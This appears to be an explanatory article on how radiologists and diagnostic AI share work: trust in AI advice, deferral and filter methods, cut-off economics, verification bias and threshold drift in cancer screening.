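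The radiologists' first answer differed from the AI's in 181 of the 600 readings. The AI was right in 109 of these and the radiologist in 72. The radiologists switched to the AI's answer only 37 times. They showed some judgement, switching in 27% of the disagreements when the AI was right and 11% when it was wrong. But to beat an AI this accurate, they needed to reject its wrong answers at more than 2.3 times the rate they rejected its right ones, and they did so at only 1.7 times the rate.

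At least a month later, the same radiologists saw a summary of their own accuracy, the AI's and the team's. They then read 100 cases with the AI's answer visible from the start. They followed its answer somewhat more often but did not clearly improve. On the 50 cases that appeared in both rounds, team accuracy was 65.7% before the feedback and 64.7% after, compared with 70.0% for the AI. Although the radiologists had read that the AI was more accurate than they were, they rated its accuracy at 2.1 out of 5 in the closing survey, slightly lower than the first time.

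The disagreements in the second round also show why a radiologist might resist the AI's answer. In 101 readings, the radiologist diagnosed cancer when the AI had found none. They were right in only 15 of these, but finding one extra cancer for about six false alarms may be worthwhile. In another 72 readings, the radiologist cleared a patient whom the AI had flagged. They were right 46 times and missed a cancer 26 times, which is harder to defend. Across all cases, the team had lower sensitivity than the AI (83.2% against 87.5%) and lower specificity (63.2% against 70.6%), so caution about missing cancer can't fully explain the shortfall.

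Consultant360's *Multinational Study* reports a similar result from a much larger group than the eight radiologists, with 61 readers from 17 countries. AI assistance raised their sensitivity for significant prostate cancer from 94.3% to 96.8% and their specificity from 46.7% to 50.1%. The AI alone did better than the readers did with or without it. In *AI-Assisted Prostate Cancer Diagnosis Using Biparametric MRI and PI-RADS v2.1*, Li, Mi and colleagues (2026) also found little sign of excessive trust. Their four doctors rarely abandoned a correct judgement to match a wrong AI output and more often corrected a wrong one.

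Clinicians may become less reluctant to accept an AI's findings as they use it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system as it introduced an AI for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year, though some still rejected about half and others accepted nearly all. They may have learned when the AI was right, or they may have stopped checking carefully. Patient mortality did not change, but it is a crude measure of diagnostic accuracy. When radiologists diagnosed a clot against the AI's advice, both the radiologist and the AI found no clot in 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days. Some of the original diagnoses may have been wrong, but a clot can also dissolve with treatment.

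### Too much and too little trust in the same person

A person can trust the AI too much on one patient and too little on the next without changing their attitude to it. In the equation from the chest X-ray experiment, a fixed weight on the AI's answer can be too high when the answer repeats what the radiologist already knows and too low when it adds a lot.

The table compares the patient from the earlier example (A) with another invented patient (B). For B, the radiologist again starts at 30%, but the AI puts the probability of the finding near zero, and most of its evidence is new. The last three rows keep d at 0.88 and vary the weight b.

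| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's own estimate | 30% | 30% |
| AI evidence as the radiologist takes it | +1.5 | −2.0 |
| What the AI really adds | −0.2 | −1.5 |
| Ideal reasoner's final estimate | 26% | 9% |
| Radiologist's final estimate, b = 0.26 | 41% | 22% |
| With half that weight, b = 0.13 | 37% | 27% |
| With twice that weight, b = 0.52 | 51% | 14% |

With the estimated weight of 0.26, the radiologist relies on the AI too much for patient A and too little for patient B. This matches the experiment, in which the AI's predictions hurt radiologists' performance when the AI was uncertain and helped when it was confident that a finding was absent. Even when the predictions helped, the radiologists improved less than they could have.

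Real people probably vary their weights too. In the experiment by Chanda and colleagues described earlier, physicians checked a language model's answers against its sources. They were much more likely to adopt an answer if a source seemed to support it, even when the answer was wrong.

General advice about trust therefore helps some patients and harms others. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) found in experiments with a medical setting that warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's biases. If a warning halved the weight the radiologist gave the AI, their estimate would improve for patient A and get worse for patient B. Encouragement to trust the AI more would do the reverse. To do better on both, the radiologist would have to know how much the AI's score adds to what they have already seen, which an ordinary display of the AI's prediction doesn't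 show.

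## How can an AI filter decide which cases to hand to a clinician?

An AI filter should clear a case itself when a clinician's reading would take more resources than its expected benefit justifies. To apply this rule, a hospital must know how likely disease is at each AI score, how well its clinicians read cases with that score, and how much worse a missed disease is than a false alarm. The simplest filters use only the AI's score. Other methods also learn from records of clinicians' past mistakes, and in simulations on past patients, some of them did better than either the AI or the clinicians alone.

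When an AI filter clears a case, nobody has to weigh the AI's answer against their own, which is the main difficulty of assisted reading. But if the AI clears a case with cancer, no clinician can catch the mistake.

### A filter for 10,000 mammograms

Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 60 of them have cancer. An AI filter clears 6,000 of the mammograms, including 3 from women with cancer, and passes the other 4,000 to a radiologist with 85% sensitivity and 97% specificity. Without the filter, the radiologist would find 51 of the 60 cancers and raise about 298 false alarms among the 9,940 healthy women.

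With the filter, only 57 cancers reach the radiologist. If the radiologist's errors are independent of the AI's, the pair finds 85% of those, or about 48. False alarms fall to about 118, because the radiologist reads only 3,943 mammograms from healthy women. Compared with working without the filter, the radiologist reads 6,000 fewer mammograms and raises 180 fewer false alarms, but finds two or three fewer cancers.

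The same AI could also work alone, with a higher cut-off that flags 85% of cancers. It would then find 51, as many as the radiologist does. The pair misses about 12 cancers, compared with 9 for either partner alone. The pair is worse than both only in missed cancers, since the AI alone would probably raise far more than 118 false alarms.

To break even on cancers, the radiologist would have to find 51 of the 57 that the AI passes on, which is 89.5%. In general,

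sensitivity needed on passed cases = radiologist's usual sensitivity / filter's sensitivity

The filter here has a sensitivity of 95%. If a filter's sensitivity is lower than the radiologist's, the formula gives more than 100%, and even a perfect reading of the passed cases can't make up for the ones the filter missed. This happened in the American simulation by Bernstein and colleagues when the cut-off was 0.20.

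If the radiologist would have missed all three of the cancers that the AI clears, the pair would still find 51, and the radiologist would catch 89.5% of the remaining cancers without reading any better than before. In practice, the AI's errors and the radiologist's probably overlap only in part. In the American data, radiologists had caught 63% of the cancers that the filter cleared, so those cancers were harder than average to find but often still detectable.

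### When is it worth clearing a case?

Let p be the probability of cancer given the AI's score, s the radiologist's sensitivity and c the radiologist's specificity. A missed cancer costs M, a false alarm costs F and a reading costs R. Then

expected loss from clearing = pM

expected loss from a human reading = p(1 − s)M + (1 − p)(1 − c)F + R

The second line counts the cancers the radiologist would miss, the false alarms they would raise and the cost of their time. The AI should clear the case if the first quantity is smaller than the second, which happens when

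p < [(1 − c)F + R] / [sM + (1 − c)F]

Suppose a missed cancer costs $100,000, a false alarm costs $1,000 and a reading costs $10. For the radiologist in the example, the cut-off is then 40/85,030, or about 1 in 2,100. Each of these inputs is uncertain, and changing any of them changes the cut-off.

The 40 in that fraction is the average cost, in dollars, of having a radiologist read a healthy woman's mammogram. It consists of $10 for the radiologist's time and $30 for the 3% chance of a $1,000 false alarm. On these figures, most of the benefit of clearing a case comes from sparing healthy women a needless recall, although people usually promote filters as a way to save labour.

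The filter in the example narrowly fails this test. Its 6,000 cleared mammograms have an average risk of 1 in 2,000, slightly above the cut-off. Clearing them saves $60,000 in readings and about $180,000 in false alarms, but it misses 2.55 cancers that the radiologist would have found, a loss valued at $255,000.

A lower cut-off could turn that loss into a gain. Suppose the 5,000 mammograms with the lowest scores contain two of the three cancers and the next 1,000 contain the third. Clearing the 5,000 gains about $30,000, while clearing the next 1,000 loses about $45,000. So the hospital should look at the risk of the cases just below the cut-off. The average risk across all cleared cases, the figure a vendor is likely to quote, can be low even when the cases near the cut-off are risky enough that somebody should read them.

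The AI could also recall some women without a reading. That costs (1 − p)F, and the same comparison shows that it is worthwhile when

p > (cF − R) / [(1 − s)M + cF]

With the figures above, this second cut-off is about 6%, so the radiologist would read only the cases with a chance of cancer between 1 in 2,100 and 1 in 17. Both formulas assume that the radiologist is equally accurate at every AI score, which is unlikely. Cancers with very high scores are often easy to see, and a radiologist who rarely misses them should read more of the high-scoring cases before anyone is recalled.

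### Fixed thresholds

The oldest approach uses only the AI's own confidence. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) summarizes the theory, which goes back to work by Chow in 1970. If every handover carries the same penalty c, measured as a fraction of the penalty for a mistake, the AI should answer only when it is at least 1 − c confident. For example, if the penalty for a handover is a twentieth of the penalty for a mistake, the AI should keep every case on which it is at least 95% sure.

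Researchers run the AI on past cases with known outcomes, find cut-offs that meet some target, and keep those cut-offs for new cases. Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2024), in *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, did this with 249,402 Danish screening examinations and a commercial AI that scores each one from 0% to 100%. They wanted about half of the examinations to go to the usual two radiologists and the number of recalls to stay the same. The cut-offs that achieved both were 3.36% and 95.29%. The AI cleared all examinations that scored below the lower cut-off and recalled all those above the upper one.

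Compared with double reading, the simulated system reduced human readings by 49.7% and raised sensitivity by 1.33 percentage points, detecting about 27 more of the 2,033 cancers. The gain came from interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a negative screening examination and the next scheduled one. The AI had flagged some of these at the negative examination. Of the cancers detected at the original screening, the system found fewer than the radiologists did.

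The extra cancers might not all have been found in real life. A woman whom the AI recalls still needs further tests, and nobody knows what those tests would have shown months before her diagnosis. Elhakim and colleagues also chose the cut-offs on the same examinations they used to measure the result, which tends to make the AI look better than it is.

A fixed threshold also ignores how good the clinician is. An AI may be unsure about a mammogram because the tissue is dense or the image is poor, and a radiologist may find the same image just as hard. Handing over that case takes up the radiologist's time and may not improve the diagnosis. The AI may also be confident enough to keep a type of case that radiologists almost never get wrong.

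### Training an AI to know when the clinician is better

Learning to defer is a family of methods that take the human's errors into account. The system learns from past cases for which it has the input (such as an image), the correct answer and the expert's answer. The aim is to follow this rule:

hand over the case if P(expert is right) ≥ P(AI's best answer is right)

Both probabilities are specific to each case, given the information available to the AI. Mozannar and Sontag prove that the rule gives the fewest errors when all errors count equally. The rule is still the standard starting point, and *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026), which deals with experts whose performance changes, restates it.

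An obvious way to apply the rule is to estimate its two sides separately, as Raghu and colleagues proposed in 2019. One model learns to diagnose from past cases, without using any information about the expert. Another learns to predict whether the expert will be right. For each new case, the system compares the first model's confidence in its own diagnosis with the second model's confidence in the expert, and gives the decision to the AI or the expert, whichever has the higher score.

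Mozannar and Sontag show why this can waste the AI's abilities. They imagine two groups of patients and an AI that can only draw a straight line between sick and healthy. The larger group's pattern is too complicated for such a line, but the expert diagnoses that group perfectly. In the smaller group, a line would easily separate the sick from the healthy. An AI trained on everyone ends up with a line that fits neither group. If it were trained to leave the larger group to the expert, its line could fit the smaller one, and together they would do very well.

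Their solution is to train the diagnosis and the handover together by adding "defer" to the list of possible answers. The AI spreads a total probability of 1 over all the answers, including "defer", and training reduces this loss:

loss = −log q(correct answer) − e × log q(defer)

Here q is the probability the AI gives to an answer, and e is 1 if the expert was right on that case and 0 if not. The AI can lower its loss by learning the correct answer or, if the expert was right, by deferring. Training therefore does less to improve the AI on cases the expert already gets right.

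With enough data and a flexible enough model, this leads to the rule above. Suppose a patient has an 80% chance of being healthy, and an expert would be right about such patients 90% of the time. The best values of q are 0.8/1.9 for "healthy", 0.2/1.9 for "sick" and 0.9/1.9 for "defer". "Defer" has the largest value, so the expert gets the case. The expert may have information that the AI lacks, such as what the patient said in the consulting room, and the AI has to learn from past cases when that information tends to help.

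Weighting all errors equally would be a bad choice for cancer screening. The radiologist in the worked example has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 97%. When the risk of cancer is 3%, answering "healthy" is right 97% of the time and the radiologist is right 96.6% of the time, so the accuracy rule clears the case. It would clear every case with a risk below 3.4%, a cut-off about 70 times as high as the 1 in 2,100 derived above. The method can use unequal weights, but someone has to supply them.

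Mozannar and Sontag tested their approach on everyday photographs, offensive posts and chest X-rays, using simulated experts for the X-rays. *DeferredSeg* (2026) extends the idea to outlining structures in medical images. It hands over parts of an image and uses real clinicians' annotations. The benefit of adding experts depended on the task and on how well they complemented the AI. On one set of images, deferring to one expert raised a standard overlap score from 96.8% to 97.4%, while deferring to three raised it to only 97.2%. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) also hand over parts of a case in *When Should Humans Step In?*, but they tested this on peer review.

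### Adding a handover to an existing AI

For legal or commercial reasons, hospitals usually can't retrain the AI they buy, but they can still learn when to use its answer. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system built for this purpose at Google and DeepMind. For each past case, CoDoC uses the AI's score, the clinician's opinion, and whether the patient turned out to have the disease, but not the images.

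CoDoC estimates how often each score occurs among patients with and without the disease, and how often the clinician was right about them. It then asks, for each score, whether the clinician or the AI would do better. Where the AI would say "healthy", the calculation amounts to

clinician's advantage = λ × (share of diseased patients who have this score and whom the clinician flags) − (1 − λ) × (share of healthy patients who have this score and whom the clinician flags)

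The hospital chooses λ, a number between 0 and 1 that represents how much it values sensitivity relative to specificity. If the advantage is positive, the clinician gets the case. This is the earlier clearing rule, except that it leaves out the cost of the reading and lets the clinician's performance vary with the AI's score. A similar calculation covers scores at which the AI would label the case "diseased". Usually the AI keeps cases with very low or very high scores and hands over those in a band in between.

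Few patients in such records have the disease. With only a few dozen cancers, many cut-offs fit the past data equally well, and nobody can tell which will work on new patients. CoDoC therefore smooths the estimates, so that each case also informs the estimate for nearby scores. In the two large datasets that Dvijotham and colleagues tried, smoothing performed almost the same as a direct search for the best cut-offs. In a small American dataset with 26 cancers for tuning, smoothing gave better results on new cases.

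The table shows some of the results on past patients, with sensitivity first and specificity second.

| Cases | Clinicians alone | AI alone | With CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| British mammograms, handover to double reading | 67.6%, 96.1% | 64.9%, 93.9% | 68.3%, 96.9% |
| American mammograms, another developer's AI | 96.7%, 84.5% | 86.7%, 70.0% | 96.7%, 90.9% |
| Chest X-rays for tuberculosis, third AI | 89.4%, 62.4% | 89.7%, 62.7% | 89.2%, 67.7% |
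| Chest X-rays for tuberculosis, fifth AI | 89.4%, 62.4% | 92.8%, 69.1% | 91.8%, 71.7% |

In the British data, CoDoC matched double reading on cancers found, raised fewer false alarms and cut human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. The reported fall in false alarms is 25%, although the specificities in the table imply about 20%. The American test set contained only about 30 cancers, so its more dramatic-looking result of 96.7% represents 29 cancers.

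Dvijotham and colleagues also say that CoDoC with a single radiologist was more accurate than double reading and needed only 15% of one reader's workload. This claim deserves some caution because, at the high-specificity setting, the single-radiologist version had a sensitivity of 64.4%, compared with 67.6% for double reading. It missed about 13 more of the 414 cancers in the test set. In their main comparisons, the researchers counted a sensitivity up to five percentage points lower as "non-inferior", which is a generous margin for a cancer programme.

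The tuberculosis data came from 23,954 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh, and five commercial AI systems. CoDoC reduced false alarms for three of the systems but gave no real improvement for the two most accurate. To find out why, the researchers gave the handover rule an unfair advantage by allowing it up to ten separate bands of scores and training it on the same cases they used to test it. Even then, it hardly beat those two AI systems working alone. Apparently, there was no range of scores in which the radiologists were clearly more accurate, so no rule based on the score could have helped. A hospital could run the same check on its own records before paying for a handover system.

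In the British data, CoDoC handed cases to clinicians more often for women over 70, for whom the AI was less reliable, although it had no information about age. It recovered much of the specificity that the AI had lost in this group but did not outperform the radiologists.

All of this evidence is historical. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, call the research purely theoretical and say none of it took place in clinics. More than three years later, *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) still describes CoDoC using its original breast cancer and tuberculosis results.

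Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) add two cut-offs to an AI more directly in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, the German decision-referral study cited earlier. They chose a low cut-off that kept 97% of cancers above it and a high cut-off that kept 98% of healthy cases below it. The AI cleared mammograms below the low cut-off. Mammograms above the high cut-off triggered a "safety net", which in the simulation meant that the AI's suspicion stood even if the radiologist had seen nothing wrong. The radiologist decided the rest without seeing the AI's opinion.

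In the example of 10,000 mammograms, the AI passes 57 cancers to the radiologist, who misses about 9 of them. If a safety net caught three of those, the pair would again find more than 51 cancers.

Moving the two cut-offs gives a hospital a range of choices. These are results from two screening sites that had contributed nothing to the AI's training:

| Reading method | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cleared by the AI |
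|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | None |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Referral, fewest readings | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Referral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Referral, highest sensitivity | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The setting with the fewest readings had almost the same sensitivity as the radiologist and far fewer false alarms. The most sensitive setting found many more cancers but raised more false alarms than either partner.

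Leibig and colleagues calculated these sensitivities using only cancers that the two radiologists and their consensus meeting had detected, so double reading would score 100% by definition. The safety net therefore recovered cancers that one radiologist missed and the other found. We can't tell from the study whether it would also recover cancers that both missed, or how many interval cancers the AI would clear. The simulation also assumed that radiologists would accept every cleared report and every warning. Vara, which makes the software, paid for the study and employed some of the researchers. German screening sites have since used this kind of software on current patients, which provides better evidence than any simulation.

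A more recent test with real radiologists' readings was less encouraging for simple deferral. In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) used the 324 chest X-rays from the experiment on radiologists described earlier. They kept the AI fixed and trained only the part that decides who gets each case. The AI alone was right on 92.0% of findings, and radiologists alone on 91.9%. Deferral between them also reached 92.0%, no better than the AI alone. The researchers suspect that the system had too little data and learned accidental patterns.

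They then gave it a third option, sending the case to a radiologist together with the AI's prediction. Accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38.2% of cases going to a radiologist, whereas radiologists who always saw the prediction scored only 92.3%. The gain from this third option is hard to reconcile with the earlier calculation from the same experiment, in which few cases were worth sending to a radiologist with AI advice.

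There are reasons to wait for these results to be replicated. Because different radiologists had read different X-rays, Sun and colleagues merged them into one average reader, who doesn't correspond to any real radiologist. The best version of the system used only the name of the finding and the AI's score. On two larger sets of X-rays, ordinary deferral did beat both partners, and the third option again did better still, but the researchers simulated the AI's answers and the effect of its advice in those tests.

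### Measuring how people do at each AI score

Most of these methods assume that clinicians will read the cases they receive as they did before. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) instead measure how people perform when they know the AI's assessment. The August 2026 version of the paper reports an experiment in which people judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. The participants were ordinary Americans from an online panel, not clinicians or professional fact-checkers.

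The method depends on one curve, V(x). It is the probability that a person gives the right answer after learning that the AI puts the chance of "true" at x. The AI's scores have to be calibrated, so an AI deciding alone is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The handover rule is then

hand over the case if V(x) > max(x, 1 − x)

To draw the curve, the researchers had 1,501 people judge 30 statements each while seeing a score from GPT-4o. At a score of 0.5, where the AI was completely unsure, people were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. When the AI was confident, people would have done better by copying it. The curves crossed at 0.33 and 0.69, so people should judge the statements with scores between those two values and the AI should judge the rest.

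A second experiment with new participants tested this division and several alternatives. Each figure in the table is the accuracy over all statements, including those the AI decided.

| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without AI advice | 68.9% |
| People, with AI advice on every statement | 72.3% |
| The AI | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without advice | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with advice | 74.9% |

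Both versions of the handover achieved synergy, meaning they did better than people alone and the AI alone, but they beat the AI by at most 1.6 points. The version without advice used a slightly narrower band, from about 0.40 to 0.67. The AI's advice on the passed cases added 0.2 points, a difference that could easily be chance. This makes sense, because the AI passes on only the cases it is unsure about.

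Better teamwork would also have added little. A statistical model that combined the AI's score with each person's own judgement as well as possible reached 75.3%.

The approach assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they are told, not on the wording or on which other cases they receive. This assumption held up reasonably well, as predictions from the first experiment were within 1.6 points of the results in the second. The predictions were least accurate for people working without advice, who did better than predicted, probably because statements that are easy for the AI are also somewhat easier for people.

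Since V(x) describes people and not the AI, the researchers could estimate the results for a better AI without recruiting anyone new. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with access to web search. Alone, it was right on 86.4% of a sample of 5,000 statements, and the best handover is predicted to raise that to 86.7%. People would receive 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o. Most of these statements lie near the edges of the band, where people are barely better than the AI. If people saw the model's score and decided every case themselves, predicted accuracy would be 83.0%, lower than the AI's accuracy alone.

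These are calculations, and nobody has yet tested them with people using the newer model. The model may also be more accurate than 86.4%, because the researchers checked 20 of its apparent errors and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them.

The numbers themselves don't apply to medicine, because about two-thirds of the statements were true, both kinds of error counted equally, and the participants had no special training. The participants also gave the AI's score roughly the right weight but trusted their own opinion too much, while the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment made a different mistake.

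A hospital could adapt the method by using the expected loss at each score instead of accuracy. It would then measure how well its radiologists read low-scoring mammograms rather than assume 85% and 97% at every score. That would take a lot of data, because at a risk of 1 in 2,100 it would need more than 100,000 readings to see 50 cancers.

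## Why is the right handover point hard to find and to keep?

To use the clearing rule, a hospital needs figures that it rarely knows well. There is no agreed figure for how bad a missed cancer is. Cancers are so rare among low-scoring cases that even large studies contain only a handful, and some of those are not discovered until years later. The risk at a given score can also change when the hospital buys a new scanner.

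### What is a missed cancer worth?

In the worked example, a missed cancer cost $100,000 and the cut-off was a risk of about 1 in 2,100. If a missed cancer cost $10,000 instead, the cut-off would rise to about 1 in 210, close to the average risk of 1 in 167 among all the women in the example.

The effect can be even larger on a real caseload. The table below uses the counts Bernstein and colleagues published for 114,229 American mammograms, with the earlier prices of $1,000 for a false alarm and $10 for a reading. It shows the cut-off with the lowest total cost if radiologists read the remaining cases as before.

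| Cost of a missed cancer | Best cut-off | Examinations cleared | Cancers lost, of the 716 radiologists had found |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0.02 | 10% | 2 |
| $50,000 | 0.07 | 46% | 46 |
| $10,000 | 0.45 | 92% | 299 |

Someone has to put a price on a missed cancer, and one approach is to use what it costs the hospital in court. Ahsen, Ayvaci and colleagues (2025), in *Economics of AI and human task sharing for decision making*, put this at between $756,156 and $1,157,866. They also assume that a reading costs $167 and that follow-up tests cost at least $1,224. Together, these figures give a cut-off of about 1 in 2,300.

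That is close to the cut-off in the worked example, but the agreement means little. The researchers define the cost of a miss as an expected value that allows for the chance that a patient sues and wins, but their lower figure is just an average settlement. If only one missed cancer in ten led to such a payment, the cut-off would be about 1 in 230. Legal payouts also measure the harm to the hospital, which may be very different from the harm to the patient.

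Another approach is to infer the price from what radiologists already do. *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* (Fan, Thompson and colleagues, 2023), written mostly by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, assumes that experienced radiologists already strike the best balance between missed cancers and false alarms. If so, American radiologists treat finding one cancer as worth 162 false alarms, and European double reading implies a figure of 111. If each false alarm costs $1,000, the cut-offs would be about 1 in 3,400 for the American figure and 1 in 2,400 for the European one.

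This method makes the strong assumption that current practice is correct. American radiologists may recall many women partly because they fear being sued. The figures are still useful for checking a proposal. In a Norwegian simulation that Fan and colleagues reanalysed, clearing 70% of examinations avoided 20 recalls per 1,000 women but missed 0.8 more cancers, or 25 recalls avoided for each additional cancer missed. By the European figure, that is a bad trade, although the calculation doesn't count the readings saved as a benefit.

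Bernstein and colleagues object that such values are hard to justify, and their framework counts errors instead. At a cut-off of 0.05, the AI clears 41,127 examinations, of which 49 have cancer, a gross miss rate of 0.12%. Radiologists had found 30 of those 49, and counting only these 30 gives a net miss rate of 0.07%. The AI also refers 129 cancers that radiologists originally missed. If radiologists caught 30% of these because they had fewer examinations to read, they would find about 39 more cancers, which exceeds the 30 lost. On that assumption, 0.05 is the highest cut-off tested at which total misses don't rise.

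The researchers suggest that regulators could set thresholds this way. The method avoids having to put a number on the harm of cancer, but the resulting cut-off depends heavily on the assumed 30%, which is only an illustration. At 10%, the highest acceptable cut-off falls to 0.03 and the AI clears 21% of examinations, while at 70% it rises to 0.09 and the AI clears 53%.

Many projects start from a workload target and never state a price for a missed cancer. Elhakim and colleagues, for instance, looked for cut-offs that would roughly halve the number of readings. Such a target still implies a price. To halve the caseload at the American centre, the AI would need a cut-off of 0.08. The last step, from 0.07 to 0.08, saves about $370,000 in readings and false alarms but misses ten cancers that radiologists had found. Anyone who takes that step is treating a missed cancer as costing less than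 $37,000, probably without having discussed it.

The choice of cut-off also matters to the women being screened. In *Australian women's judgements about using artificial intelligence to read mammograms*, 50 women in discussion groups were positive about the technology, but they expected it to perform very well, and equally well for everyone, with humans still central. These expectations are hard to express in dollars, but they fit poorly with a cut-off chosen to meet a staffing target.

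### Too few cancers to learn from

Suppose a hospital has settled on a limit of 1 in 2,100 and wants to show that its cleared cases are below it. If it follows n cleared cases and finds no cancer, the highest miss rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is the p that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

To show that the rate is below 1 in 2,100, the hospital therefore needs about 6,300 cleared cases with complete follow-up and no cancers. It would probably fail this test even if the true rate were half the limit, 1 in 4,200, because there would be a 78% chance of at least one cancer among the 6,300 cases. With one cancer, the hospital would need about 10,000 cases to show the same thing.

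In the American data, three of the 11,287 examinations with the lowest scores were of patients with cancer, or 1 in 3,800. The upper bound on that rate is about 1 in 1,500, so more than 11,000 cases aren't enough to show that the true rate is below 1 in 2,100. A hospital also needs to know the risk just below the cut-off, where there are fewer cases, ideally for each scanner and patient group.

A handful of cancers can therefore determine the best cut-off. If each missed cancer costs $100,000, the total savings at cut-offs of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 differ by at most $40,000. If one of the cancers that radiologists found had scored slightly below 0.02 instead of slightly above it, the best cut-off would have been 0.03, and the AI would have cleared 21% of examinations instead of 10%.

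An AI can also miss a large share of abnormalities even when few of the cases it clears are abnormal. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies of AI that clears normal chest X-rays. In an Indian study of about a million images, only about 1 in 1,000 cleared X-rays was abnormal, by their reconstruction. That rate was low because abnormalities were rare in that population, even though the AI had missed a third of them.

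### Misses that come to light late or never

These calculations assume that we eventually learn which cleared patients had cancer. Usually only women who are recalled get further tests, so an earlier decision determines which patients' records promptly show whether they had cancer. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and they call the error it causes in measured accuracy verification bias.

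This makes an AI filter look better than it is. In the example of 10,000 mammograms, the filter and the radiologist together missed 12 cancers. Suppose that five of the 12 cause symptoms before the next screening, and that one of those five is in a woman the filter cleared.

| | Truth | Known within weeks | Known before the next screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers the AI cleared | 3 | 0 | 1 |
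| Cancers passed on and found | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Cancers passed on and missed | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| Filter's measured sensitivity | 95% | 100% | 98% |
| Measured risk in cleared cases | 1 in 2,000 | None | 1 in 6,000 |

The British evaluation of Google's AI, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, shows how large the effect can be. The AI's sensitivity was 91.3% when only cancers found at the original screening were counted, but 54.1% when those found over the next 39 months were included. Of the 2,001 cancers in the study, 789 were found only at the following screening round, and some of these may not have been visible at the original one.

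Verification bias can also make an AI look worse than it is. In a simulation on old records, the AI may flag a woman whom radiologists cleared, so she never had the biopsy that might have proved the AI right. Elhakim and colleagues list this as a limitation of their Danish results.

How well a cut-off works for women with incomplete follow-up is also largely unknown, because both studies excluded many of them. Bernstein and colleagues left out women without at least a year of follow-up in the same health system. The British researchers excluded women with neither a cancer diagnosis nor a later normal screen, and acknowledge that this may have removed some who struggle to attend screening.

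The problem gets worse once a filter is in use, because radiologists stop reading the low-scoring cases, and their recalls used to reveal some of the cancers there. The hospital now learns promptly only about cases above the cut-off. It can find out fairly quickly that the cut-off is too low, because the cases just above it hardly ever turn out to be cancer. If the cut-off is too high, it finds out slowly, as cancers are diagnosed in women who were told they were healthy.

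### When the scores shift

A well-chosen cut-off can also become unsuitable later. In the British study, researchers set thresholds for two London services using data from about 2016, then ran the AI on current patients in late 2023 without letting it affect care. Within about two weeks, they saw that the AI was marking far too many women for recall. It marked 11.3% at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers.

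The AI still ranked cases as well as before, so the problem was the threshold. The researchers suspect the causes were newer scanners, a different mix of patients and changes in how the radiologists read images. In their older data, the AI had recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer scanner and 6.3% of those imaged on an older model from the same manufacturer.

The Swiss study *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* found a shift in the other direction. The AI's median score was 10 on Siemens machines, 8 on GE and only 3 on Philips, and the best thresholds were 37, 30 and 16 respectively. With a single threshold of 23, the AI failed to flag 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on the Philips images, compared with 2 of 62 on Siemens and 2 of 20 on GE.

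A downward shift in scores is more dangerous for an AI filter than an upward one because it is harder to notice. Staff in London could see the extra recalls within weeks. If scores fall, the filter clears more cases, and staff first notice a lighter workload.

Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in use at a large healthcare organization. None kept the performance it had shown in validation, and loss of calibration was often an early sign of the decline. Four systems at one organization are too few to show how common drift is. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a well-known study in which 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset got worse over time, but cautions that this figure is not an estimate for clinical tools and that drift is a risk rather than a certainty.

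Better software also moves the handover point. The acceptable risk for a cleared case depends on costs and on the radiologist, so a new AI doesn't change it. But the new AI will reach that risk at a different score, so a hospital that keeps its old cut-off after an upgrade will clear cases at a different risk than it intended. The new AI can probably also clear a larger share of cases at the acceptable risk. In the fact-checking experiment described earlier, a better model left far fewer statements worth handing to people. Ahsen and colleagues find that as an AI improves, the cheapest arrangement can change from radiologists alone to a filter and eventually to full automation.

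### Mistakes the AI is confident about

Even with a perfectly maintained threshold, the AI will miss a cancer that it scores as very low risk. Radiologists had found two of the three cancers in the lowest-scoring tenth of the American examinations. Lowering the cut-off to protect those women would leave almost no examinations for the AI to clear.

Unfamiliar images may make such errors more common. In the Swiss study, the median score for cancers was 75 on Siemens images and 74 on GE images, but 28 on Philips images. The company says the AI was trained mostly on images from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. The researchers think limited training on Philips images explains the low scores, although image processing or detector design could also be responsible. The sample was also small, with 33 cancers.

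A low score alone doesn't show whether the AI has found good evidence of health or can't recognize cancer in images from this machine.

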